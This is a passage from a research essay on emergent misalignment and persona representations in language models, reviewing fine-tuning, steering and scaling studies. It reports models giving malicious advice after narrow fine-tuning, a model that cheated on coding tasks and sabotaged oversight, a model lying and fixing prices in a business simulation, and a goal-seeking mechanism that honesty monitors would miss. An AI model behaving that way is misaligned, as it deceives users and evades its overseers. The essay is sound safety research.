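Other results fit this explanation. The humour vector appeared later than the evil vector, and humour has less vocabulary of its own than malice does. The vectors for evil and impoliteness, which share a hostile tone, changed in parallel during training. The first evil vector had almost no effect on the chat model, possibly because a few hostile associations are not enough to change the behaviour of a well-trained Assistant.

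The case for a vocabulary direction is weaker at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three evil vectors from the finished base model, using descriptions of Alex, short dialogues and stories. They had asked for the stories in plain language without emotional phrasing. In one story, a woman finds her friend's saved passwords and thinks about what she could do with them. In the dialogues, Alex gives advice such as staying cold towards a worried colleague to keep them nervous. These examples are malicious but contain few violent words.

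The three vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, yet the story vector raised the evil score of dialogues by 25.5 points, and the description vector raised it by 21.5. A vector that encoded only a list of hostile words would be unlikely to carry over so well. The effects on stories were smaller, between 3.7 and 6.7 points, and the smallest was not significant. Repeating this comparison at 12.6 billion tokens would show whether the earliest vectors also carry over, provided the model could handle the longer formats by then.

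A more direct test would keep the words the same. Consider these two sentences:

> She gave the dog the medicine and hid the poison.
>
> She gave the dog the poison and hid the medicine.

A direction for hostile vocabulary should give both sentences nearly the same score at the full stop, but a direction for malice should give the second a much higher score. Researchers could write a few hundred such pairs and compare their scores at all 17 checkpoints. They could also include police reports and charity appeals, in which decent writers describe terrible things.

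The result might well change during training. A direction could at first represent hostile language and gradually come to depend on who does what to whom, because that improves the network's predictions. The rise in cosine from 0.3 is compatible with such a change. The direction would then come from pretraining, but when we say it first appeared would depend on how much of its final meaning we require it to have.

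### Shuffling the traits

Running sentences through an existing model can show what a direction tracks, but not why the network learned it. The network may have a variable for honesty because each person's honesty is consistent from one subject to the next. A researcher could test this by training a model on text with that consistency removed and everything else unchanged.

Suppose she creates a first corpus of 100,000 documents, each following one invented person through six episodes, such as a lost wallet, a tax return and a used car. Each episode states the facts and then reports what the person says about them over several sentences. Every person is either honest in all six episodes or dishonest in all six. To make the second corpus, she swaps episodes between documents, exchanging wallet episodes only for other wallet episodes and so on, and changes the names to match. Each person is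 now honest in some episodes and dishonest in others, at random.

The two corpora contain the same episodes, so every word except the names appears equally often in both. The researcher would also have to balance the episodes so that each statement, such as "the wallet was empty", is a lie in half of its appearances and true in the other half. Then no single word would indicate whether the speaker is lying.

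She then trains the same kind of network on each corpus. On the first corpus, a network that infers honesty from the wallet episode will have a lower loss on the tax return. On the second, inferring honesty still helps the network make predictions within an episode, but carrying it over doesn't lower the loss on the next one.

If consistency produces the shared variable, a vector extracted from wallet episodes should change what people say about their taxes in the first network and have a much smaller effect in the second. If the vectors depend only on vocabulary, they should work equally well in both. Joshi and colleagues found the first pattern with their invented agents, but their text consisted of equations. Jerpelea's experiment with 400,000 documents suggests that using prose on this scale is feasible.

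The second network might also develop a single direction for honesty, which would be a problem for the explanation. This could happen because comparing a statement with the facts is much the same task in every episode, so one mechanism can do it for all of them. The direction would still come from pretraining and might steer behaviour just as well, but it would exist because the network reuses that mechanism, not because human character is consistent.

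## Testing whether one variable governs many behaviours

A variable is "compact" in the third sense if it alone shifts many behaviours. Steering is a poor test of this because the researcher chooses the vector. A vector averaged over a hundred malicious replies could combine a dozen separate mechanisms, such as one for cruel remarks and another for dangerous advice, and adding it would change them all at once.

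Fine-tuning can test this without anyone choosing a direction in the model's activations. Suppose developers fine-tune a chatbot only on wrong advice about car maintenance. If the network controls each kind of bad behaviour separately, only the chatbot's car advice should get worse. If one variable governs them all, its answers about money and medicine should get worse too.

In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on bad car advice. They told both this version and the original that they needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas. The original model's list began with freelancing and selling valuables, while the retrained model's began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

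### Six thousand insecure programs

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each followed by a program with a security flaw, such as one that lets an attacker insert commands into a database. Nothing in the replies mentioned the flaws. A control dataset had safe programs instead of flawed ones.

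They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, give the misalignment rates as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The misaligned replies included misogyny and a wish to destroy humanity.

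The exact rates may depend on how replies are scored. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes work in which re-scoring the same replies with a different judge or threshold changed the rate substantially.

Broad misbehaviour might also arise because any further training wears away a model's safety training and leaves it closer to the base model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also found that training on incorrect advice in eight other fields, including law, health and personal finance, produced broad misalignment, while training on correct advice in the same fields did not.

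Drake and Eberstadt checked for erosion inside Qwen2.5-32B. All their fine-tuned chat models had moved about equally far back towards the base model, whether they had trained on safe or insecure code. So erosion happens, but it doesn't explain why only some of the models were misaligned.

### Inferring who wrote the code

In the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. OpenAI expresses the same idea by asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave in other situations.

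Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the programmer is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious programmer is four times as likely as an honest one to write an insecure program when nobody asked for one. Each such program multiplies the odds by 4, so after ten of them the odds are

(1/1,000) × 4¹⁰ ≈ 1,049

or about 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. After the first five they are about even. If the user asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, an honest programmer would write it as readily as a malicious one. Each program then multiplies the odds by 1, and they stay at 1 to 1,000.

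This leaves out careless programmers, who are far more common than malicious ones. Suppose that for every malicious programmer there are 100 careless ones and 1,000 who are honest and careful. The probabilities after ten unrequested insecure programs depend on how often careless programmers write them:

| Programmer | Starting weight | If careless ones write them twice as often as careful ones | If careless ones write them four times as often |
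|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and careful | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Careless | 100 | 9% | 99% |
| Malicious | 1 | 91% | 1% |

In the last column, malicious and careless programmers write insecure code equally often, so the code is not evidence for one over the other, and the inference account predicts a careless Assistant. It predicts a malicious one only if the flaws look more deliberate than careless.

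Some of Wang and colleagues' results fit this. They mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice was bad, but for code the figure was 75%. That makes sense if dangerous medical advice is stronger evidence of malice than a security flaw, which many well-meaning programmers leave by accident. Subtly wrong advice also caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which was often cartoonish. Models trained on cartoonish advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, which is consistent with their representing the author as joking.

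The prediction about requested code also has support. Tan and colleagues introduced inoculation prompting, in which developers add a training prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. Drake and Eberstadt applied it to the 6,000 insecure programs, presenting them as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. Misaligned replies fell from 4.75% to 0.0% in a chat model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in a base model. Insecure code also fell from 28% to 10% of the chat model's coherent programs, so inoculation weakened the habit of writing insecure code as well as its spread to other behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition once.

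If examples work as evidence about character, more revealing examples should have a larger effect. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on either the incorrect advice from Wang and colleagues or answers to questions about health, careers and cars in the voice of an evil character. The evil replies made both models much more misaligned, while the incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment.

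Training on the evil replies barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so general damage to the model doesn't explain their effect. Training on incorrect advice did lower those scores. Su and colleagues also trained models on sycophantic replies and confident fabrications. All three traits carried over to fields outside the training data, though evil carried over less strongly than the other two.

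This result is less surprising than emergent misalignment, because going from open malice about cars to open malice about health takes very little inference. It is more striking that incorrect advice had almost no effect, since similar data strongly affected GPT-4o, and the difference shows that how far a narrow fault spreads clearly depends on the model.

### Where training departs from the calculation

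Gradient descent doesn't keep a list of possible programmers and update their odds, so the result can differ a lot from Bayes' rule.

The calculation gives far too much certainty. With all 6,000 programs, the odds in favour of malice would have about 3,600 digits, so every reply should come from a malicious character. But GPT-4o gave misaligned replies only about a fifth of the time. A malicious person can answer many questions innocently, which may explain part of the gap, but that seems unlikely to explain Qwen's rate of 4.7% as well.

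Training also gives recent examples far more influence than earlier ones. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had misaligned with insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, its misalignment was close to zero. If an honest programmer were four times as likely as a malicious one to write each secure program, 120 of them would cancel only 120 of the original 6,000 insecure programs. But a difference in reply length may explain the quick recovery. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate realignment at first, then traced it largely to the misaligning and realigning replies having different lengths. With the lengths equalized, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

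The clearest departure from the calculation involves the training method, which the calculation doesn't include. Full fine-tuning updates all of a network's weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and learns small corrections. LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions each correction can use. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same insecure programs with both methods. LoRA at rank 32 produced 3.4% misaligned replies, and full fine-tuning produced 0.3%, no more than background noise. In a separate series of LoRA runs, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The evidence about the programmer was the same in every run.

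Some misalignment may arise without the model inferring a bad character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-voted answers caused broad misalignment, and the highest-voted ones caused it to a lesser degree, even though readers had judged them good and they should have been evidence of a decent author. Wang and colleagues saw a small, similar effect from ordinary human-written data. They suspect that training a model on text unlike its own makes it slightly incoherent, and that some of its garbled replies happen to look malicious.

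### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues analysed GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million directions, called features, of which 64 could be active on any token. They trained it on activations from the base model as it processed pretraining text, because they hypothesised that the important features form in pretraining.

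They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, using 44 test prompts, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They steered with each one and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a feature they called the "toxic persona". Adding its direction misaligned the original GPT-4o, which then replied in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models almost eliminated misalignment caused by training on insecure code, and reduced misalignment caused by bad legal advice to a lesser extent.

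The pretraining documents that activate the feature most are mainly quotations from morally dubious characters. In one, captured German airmen laugh about shooting up a crowd in a market square. In another, from fan fiction, a character plots to trap Harry Potter into marriage. In chats, the feature is most active on jailbreaks that tell the model to take on a persona.

This is some evidence that the feature tracks a speaker and not just hostile vocabulary. The schemer's speech contains hardly any violent words, and the feature is often most active on tokens that aren't offensive. Wang and colleagues say that many of the ten features track properties shared across long stretches of a document.

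Finding one feature across so many fine-tuned models is more impressive than finding features that steer misalignment, because the search covered a thousand candidates. Across the synthetic datasets, how much the feature's activity rose perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although those models still scored 0% for misalignment. It rose again in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main test, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

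GPT-4o wrote the bad advice after being told to be wrong, so the models fine-tuned on that advice might have copied traces of the character GPT-4o adopted while writing it. Reinforcement learning helps address this objection because the model writes its own replies and receives only a score for each. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" instead of ChatGPT.

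Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its replies misaligned. They also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such a search shows which documents activate a feature, but not which ones led the model to learn it.

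### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its training data by becoming malicious in general or only about medicine. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., ICLR 2026) compares these two solutions. Zhang and colleagues summarize it as finding that the general solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Drake and Eberstadt say the general solution also had a lower loss.

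Suppose a network already has a variable for malice and is fine-tuned on harmful answers to medical questions. The general solution is to raise that variable for every topic. The narrow solution raises it only for medical questions, which requires an extra component that recognizes the topic. Because the training data contain only medical questions, this component doesn't reduce the loss, so gradient descent isn't pushed to build it.

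Zhang and colleagues tried to get a narrower result by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. The narrow solution therefore seems hard to find by accident, at least for this model and dataset.

Full fine-tuning on insecure code, however, did teach a model to write insecure code with little broader misalignment. In Drake and Eberstadt's run, the share of insecure programs rose from 3.1% early in training to 13.9% by step 67, while the share of misaligned replies to the open questions never exceeded 0.75%. They think full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, whereas a low-rank correction has too little and uses the existing malice direction instead.

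To test this, they pushed the chat model's activations along the malice direction as it read the training programs, and measured how the loss changed. The slope was −0.52 for insecure programs and about zero for a random direction, so raising malice helped the model predict the insecure code. After full fine-tuning the slope was almost zero, as we would expect if the new mechanism had taken over. But before fine-tuning, the slope for secure programs was already −0.37, so only the difference of 0.15 could reflect malice.

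The explanation also doesn't generalize easily. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave about 22% misaligned replies in the same Qwen model, and Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that these tasks are closer to general malice in those models, but their direct measure of closeness barely distinguished medical advice from code, and they couldn't measure it in GPT-4o.

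### Moving the direction and removing it

If a direction causes misalignment, adding it to a model that never had the bad training should also produce misaligned replies. Drake and Eberstadt extracted a persona vector for misalignment from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another version that shared only its pretraining with the first. Over three repetitions, an average of 2.83% of the second model's replies were misaligned (about 23 in 800), compared with about 1.1% (about 9 in 800) when they added random directions of the same length.

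The effect is small but specific, since a sentiment direction applied at the same strength did not produce it. The misaligned replies were spread over all eight questions. A fourth repetition was excluded because its source model had given only one misaligned reply, too few to compute a direction.

The direction also seems to exist before post-training. A classifier using the base model's activations separated misaligned replies from aligned ones with a score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge that the base model's training text may have included chatbot output.

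Removing a direction tests whether a model relies on it. The experiment used the model trained on bad medical advice because it gave misaligned replies often enough for a drop to be measurable. Removing its own direction from a band of layers reduced misaligned replies from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left them at about 22%. Removing its own direction from every layer reduced them to 3.1% but also made replies less coherent. So the direction accounts for about half of the misbehaviour in this case, and perhaps more.

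Interventions during training gave contrasting results. Removing the direction throughout LoRA training on insecure code reduced misalignment to 2.0% of coherent prose replies, compared with 5.1% for removing a random direction. But subtracting a fixed amount of the direction throughout full fine-tuning of a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%. Training seems to have compensated for the subtraction by making the model push harder the other way.

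Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast to the training data, since bad medical advice is openly harmful and insecure code isn't. But the interventions also differed. Training can offset a fixed amount subtracted along a direction, but it can't use a direction that has been removed completely. Using the same intervention on both datasets would separate these explanations.

### Evidence for several variables

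In Qwen, the bad datasets did not all produce the same direction. Removing the direction found in the insecure-code model also failed to remove the medical model's misalignment. If a single malice variable caused all emergent misalignment, every bad dataset should produce the same direction, and removing it should make every model aligned again.

Drake and Eberstadt also compared directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They first rescaled the activation space to even out the variance, because activations share a lot of variation unrelated to malice. The code and medical directions then had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeating the training on insecure code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 to one another, so the differences between datasets aren't just noise. Cosines depend on the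 choice of scale (the financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57 before the rescaling), so the failed removal is the stronger evidence. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the misaligned persona is a subspace with a partly shared component.

Wang and colleagues found a similar variety in GPT-4o. Many of their ten features related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one for sarcastic characters in fiction. The ten were more alike than random features but had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code talked more about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice gave users more harmful advice. No single feature reproduced the behaviour of any of these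 models.

When training on bad advice misaligns a model, it also makes some features less active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on those whose activity fell most. Several related to answering questions and giving advice. The one that fell most is active on explanatory web pages and, in chats, where the Assistant's turn begins. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%.

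The steering results suggest that this feature and the toxic persona are not opposite ends of one scale, so losing the helpful Assistant is a different change from gaining the toxic persona. Adding the toxic persona readily made the original GPT-4o misaligned, whereas subtracting helpful-assistant features did so only to a limited extent. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that, in open models, misalignment training suppressed features for safety and for the Assistant's identity.

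Even a shared variable seems to affect some questions more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that after narrow fine-tuning, average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 across questions. They could predict 20–50% of this variation from the model's activations on the questions before fine-tuning.

### Whether the characters themselves deteriorate

All of these explanations assume that a misaligned model can still play characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also damages this ability. They had models from four families play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. Each character rated each statement ten times.

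Training GPT-4o on insecure code made its characters' answers more extreme. The model chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. A measure of how consistently each character repeated its own ratings also fell, by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code, so most of the instability comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

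The damage was limited to some behaviours. No model showed a statistically detectable drop in MMLU accuracy, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a task that required looking up numbers in a table and replying in the same format.

Costa and Vicente then used the participation ratio to measure how many dimensions separated 1,000 characters inside Qwen3-235B. If fine-tuning had only added the same amount of malice to every character, this number would not have changed. At the last layer it was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than in the secure-code model. This is weak evidence that the space of characters shrinks, because the difference between the two fine-tuned models was only half a percentage point when averaged over all 94 layers, and each was trained only once.

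Before fine-tuning on insecure code, the models gave low ratings for care and fairness when they played openly toxic characters. After fine-tuning, most of them rated care and fairness highly without any role-play, along with nearly everything else. A model that had simply switched to a malicious character shouldn't answer like that. But the fine-tuned models' average alignment scores on open questions also fell from around 90 to between 42 and 68, so they may have become both more malicious and less consistent in playing any one character.

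## Forecasting whether value dispositions stay compact in larger models

Most of the open models in these experiments have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and developers already train much larger ones. Increasing model size could affect the three kinds of compactness differently. For instance, a larger model might need more dimensions to describe its characters but still have one direction for malice that changes its advice on subjects as different as cars and medicine.

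### What a larger model can afford

Representing a trait takes up capacity that the network could use to predict something else. With more parameters, representing the trait takes less away from other predictions. More data gives the network enough examples of rare traits to learn from. If a trait matters in one document in a million, a corpus of ten million documents has about ten examples of it, and a corpus of ten billion has about ten thousand.

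We should therefore expect larger models to represent more traits. How much difference this makes depends on how useful the additional traits are. In an invented example, traits are ranked by how much they improve prediction, and the k-th trait helps 1/k as much as the first, so the second helps half as much and the tenth helps a tenth as much. A network represents every trait that helps by at least some minimum amount. If the minimum is 1/10 of what the first trait contributes, the network represents ten traits. A larger network with half that minimum represents 20.

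| Minimum worth | Traits represented | Leading trait's share of total worth | Traits needed for 70% of total worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 34% | 4 |
| 1/20 | 20 | 28% | 7 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 19% | 21 |

In the first two rows, the number of traits doubles while the leading trait's share falls only from 34% to 28%. So one axis can stay dominant as the number of dimensions grows.

The result depends heavily on how quickly usefulness falls from one trait to the next. If the k-th trait is worth 1/k², halving the minimum usefulness raises the number of traits from 10 to only 14 and lowers the leading trait's share from 65% to 63%. If the k-th trait is worth 1/√k, the same halving raises the number from 10 to 40 and lowers the leading share from 20% to 9%. Nobody has measured this curve for value dispositions, so we can predict from the explanation that the number of traits will rise, but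 not how fast.

### Adding traits without losing the broad ones

Variables for broad traits should persist as models grow because they improve predictions throughout a document. They also seem to form early. A larger network trained on the same text would probably also first learn what improves its predictions most, and could then build finer distinctions on top of it. This is an extrapolation, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed persona vectors through pretraining only in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

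Geng and colleagues argue that the two main axes they found, roughly competence and warmth, reflect a regularity in how people describe one another, and they expect other systems trained on human language to converge on the same axes. This is plausible for the leading axes, but they tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, and a larger model could have these two axes and many others.

That spare capacity could make value dispositions less compact in larger models. Suppose Tom pocketed his neighbour's money but is scrupulous about his expenses at work. A small network might predict his expenses claim from a single value for honesty and be wrong every time. A larger one could represent his honesty at work separately and lower its loss after a scene or two in the office. The general variable would still help it predict what Tom does in a new setting, such as his first scene at the tax office.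 The finer distinctions would therefore add dimensions without replacing the broad one.

Spare capacity also lets a network represent correlations it would otherwise ignore. In the car seller example, ignoring the link between her honesty and her knowledge increased the prediction loss on her next statement by only 0.02 bits. Training is more likely to produce such small improvements after it has made the larger ones. The synthetic networks that Shai and colleagues trained on noisy data followed this pattern, adding dimensions only late in training.

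### Counting dimensions as models grow

Lu and colleagues found 4 components for roles in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. These models come from three families, so differences other than size could explain the increase. Qwen has only 19% more parameters than Gemma but twice the count, so size is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference in components between them. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as "methodical" and "flippant", instead of roles, they found 4 components in both Gemma and Qwen and 7 in Llama.

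(The last column of the invented table, with 4, 7 and 21, looks a lot like the counts for roles. That is a coincidence. Three numbers can fit many rules, and a trait's usefulness for prediction is not the same thing as its share of the variance.)

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) extracted one direction per model for each of the Big Five traits. Across model sizes, three principal components explained more than 90% of the variance among the five directions. This is a weak test of whether value dispositions stay compact, because five vectors can vary in at most four dimensions once their average is subtracted, so three components would cover 75% even if the traits were entirely unrelated. A model with a thousand further traits could also produce the same result, and the Big Five leave out most of what people mean by malice.

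No published study appears to have counted the dimensions of character in several sizes of one model family. A good study would feed every model the same replies, as Lu and colleagues did when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma. Otherwise a larger model might seem to have more dimensions only because it plays characters better. The study would also need a separate vector for each setting, to detect the finer distinctions that a larger model is expected to add.

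### Whether traits stay on straight lines

The softmax argument, which ties a trait's direction at the last layer to the odds of words, applies to a network of any size. A larger model should predict those odds more accurately, which makes its direction for hostility more consistent where hostile people write alike and less consistent where they don't, as with sarcasm. So we can't tell from this argument whether traits will become more or less linear overall.

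A wider residual stream has room for more directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so a network can add traits without making the existing ones interfere with each other. This is a modest reason to expect trait directions to persist in larger models.

The only measurements here from a proper series of model sizes are of ordinary concepts, not value dispositions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) steered Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and measured how much this raised the probability of target words. Steering worked for 5 of 23 concepts in the smallest model and 9 in the largest, where the average effect was about 3.4 times as large. Both measures levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

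Steering did not get worse with size in this model family, which is evidence against the idea that spare capacity leads networks to store concepts in more tangled forms. But the smallest model may have failed on some concepts only because it hadn't learned them. The largest model in the family is also much smaller than current chatbots, and being an animal is a much simpler property than being honest. It seems more likely than not that broad traits such as hostility will keep usable directions in larger models, mainly because neither the theory nor the data gives a reason to expect otherwise.

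### Emergent misalignment at different sizes

Developers have induced emergent misalignment in models of many sizes, so it could help test whether one variable still shifts many behaviours in larger models. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because size could affect misalignment in two opposite ways. A larger model has more capacity to learn a narrow fault without changing anything else, which would reduce misalignment. But Marks and colleagues would expect a model to generalize by inferring what sort of character writes insecure code, and a larger model may be better at that inference, which would increase misalignment. If misalignment rises with size, the shared variable may have become more important, or larger models may only be better at recognising malice.

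Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a rise. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They had each model complete 240 neutral openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured emergent misalignment as the gap between the two versions' scores. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions of the betrayal opening, the speaker ended the friendship when the model had been trained on secure code, but tracked the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

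Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, had a statistically significant gap in both training runs. Across all 13 models, the gap had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of parameters, mostly because of the models with more than 200 billion parameters. When the researchers trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation was 0.90.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship with size in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. It measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on questions outside the training topic. A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means that the model now behaves badly every time. The two studies together allow five comparisons within a family:

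| Family | Parameters (billions) | Misalignment in the smaller model | Misalignment in the larger model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 and 32 | 0.236 | 0.197 | *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* |
| Gemma 3 | 4 and 12 | 0.217 | 0.220 | *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* |
| Qwen3 | 4 and 235 | About 0 points | 1.0 and 1.2 points | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 | About 0 points | 1.0 and 2.1 points | Schreiber and Goldstein |
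| GPT-OSS | 20 and 120 | −1.0 points | No significant effect | Schreiber and Goldstein |

(Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two training runs. Only the second was significant for Llama.)

The evidence conflicts even for a single pair of models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training on medical data made about 42% of replies from Qwen3-32B misaligned, and at most 9% from Qwen3-8B. In the first row of the table, however, the larger model is slightly less affected. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Dickson's study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models were less misaligned, though the trend was not significant.

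Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein chose a learning rate for each model, while *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used the same rate for all of them and trained each model only once per dataset. Fine-tuning also damaged the smaller models more in some respects, lowering the share of coherent replies by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 12.9 in Qwen3-32B. The scores exclude incoherent replies, so they cover a different share of each model's output.

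It is even unclear how to measure a model's size. Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so by that measure it is smaller than Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Schreiber and Goldstein count total parameters, which is reasonable if storage capacity matters most, but the order of the models would change if computation per token mattered more.

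### How many behaviours move together

The number of behaviours that change at once matters more for compactness than the amount of misalignment. We can estimate this number by applying the participation ratio formula to the eight average scores that *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* gives for each model. The result would be 8 if all the behaviours changed equally and 1 if only one changed. It is 6.7 for Qwen3-8B, 6.6 for Qwen3-32B, 4.7 for Gemma-3-4B and 5.0 for Gemma-3-12B. So there is no sign that fine-tuning affects fewer behaviours in the larger model of either pair.

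This is the closest we have to a direct test of the third kind of compactness, and its result supports the view that this compactness persists in larger models. But the scores are averages over 13 training datasets, so a model that responded to each dataset with a different narrow fault would also look broadly misaligned. The models also differ in size by a factor of only three or four.

Differences between generations of models may matter more. In the newer Gemma-4-31B, the score for deception was 0.425 and none of the other seven scores exceeded 0.066, for a ratio of only 1.9. These scores may exaggerate how narrow the change was, because the models were already deceptive in about half to two-thirds of their answers before fine-tuning, and the scoring method magnifies changes that start from a high rate. Still, if later generations show the same pattern, a developer who pushed along a single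 malice direction would miss most of what fine-tuning changes in them.

Fine-tuned models already show signs of several variables. Pairs with identical misalignment rates on the original eight open questions still differed in individual behaviours. The median pair's largest difference was 0.28, four times what resampling the questions would produce. A single rate left 40.5% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that only 5 of 15 affected cases had both worse alignment scores and more false answers on a truthfulness test.

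Broad misalignment also usually came late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, before its alignment had changed significantly. If the network had learned the task simply by raising a variable for malice, we would expect the skill and the misalignment to appear together. A small rise in malice could have gone undetected at step 8, but the large gap in timing suggests that much of the early learning came from a narrower change. Capacity alone does not easily explain why the largest models learned a narrow skill first and became broadly misaligned later.

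Costa and Vicente's results also allow a comparison across sizes, though the two models come from different Qwen generations. They trained Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, and Qwen3.6, with 35 billion, on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. In both models, the characters' average answers to a moral questionnaire became 4% to 16% more spread out, and their consistency across repetitions fell by 38% to 47%. Neither change looks like a uniform shift across characters.

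### Representing a value without pursuing it

A network needs to represent Tom's greed to predict his lines, but it can do this without acting greedily itself. The same is true of every value in its training text. A larger network may represent hundreds of values in fine detail, while the Assistant's conduct depends on only a few of them, or on a habit unrelated to any of them.

A language model's answer can contradict its own reasoning. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model concluded in its written reasoning that this was correct, but began its reply with "No" before correcting itself. Marks and colleagues attribute the slip to a strong tendency to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. A habit like this could presumably also influence a model's decisions about honesty.

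Task rewards make this kind of gap more likely, because they depend on results and not on character. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business and maximize its profits, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The persona account can explain this if the network started playing a ruthless trader, but then its activations should have moved towards dishonesty when the lying began. If they stayed where they are in an ordinary helpful conversation, something other than the variable for dishonest characters would have caused the lying. We could check this by measuring the activations during such a simulation.

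A mechanism for choosing characters, like the one Marks and colleagues illustrate with Alice and Bob, could also pursue a goal. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to detect when a user is losing interest and switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then behave as if its goal were to keep the user talking, even though none of the characters has that goal.

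They expect such a mechanism to be simple compared with the characters it selects between. It might not work in unfamiliar situations, and its goal would be easy to guess from what developers had rewarded. These are good reasons to doubt that it would be a sophisticated hidden planner. But knowing the likely goal helps only if somebody looks for it, and a monitor that tracks only the Assistant's honesty and malice would not detect it.

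### When less of the text comes from people

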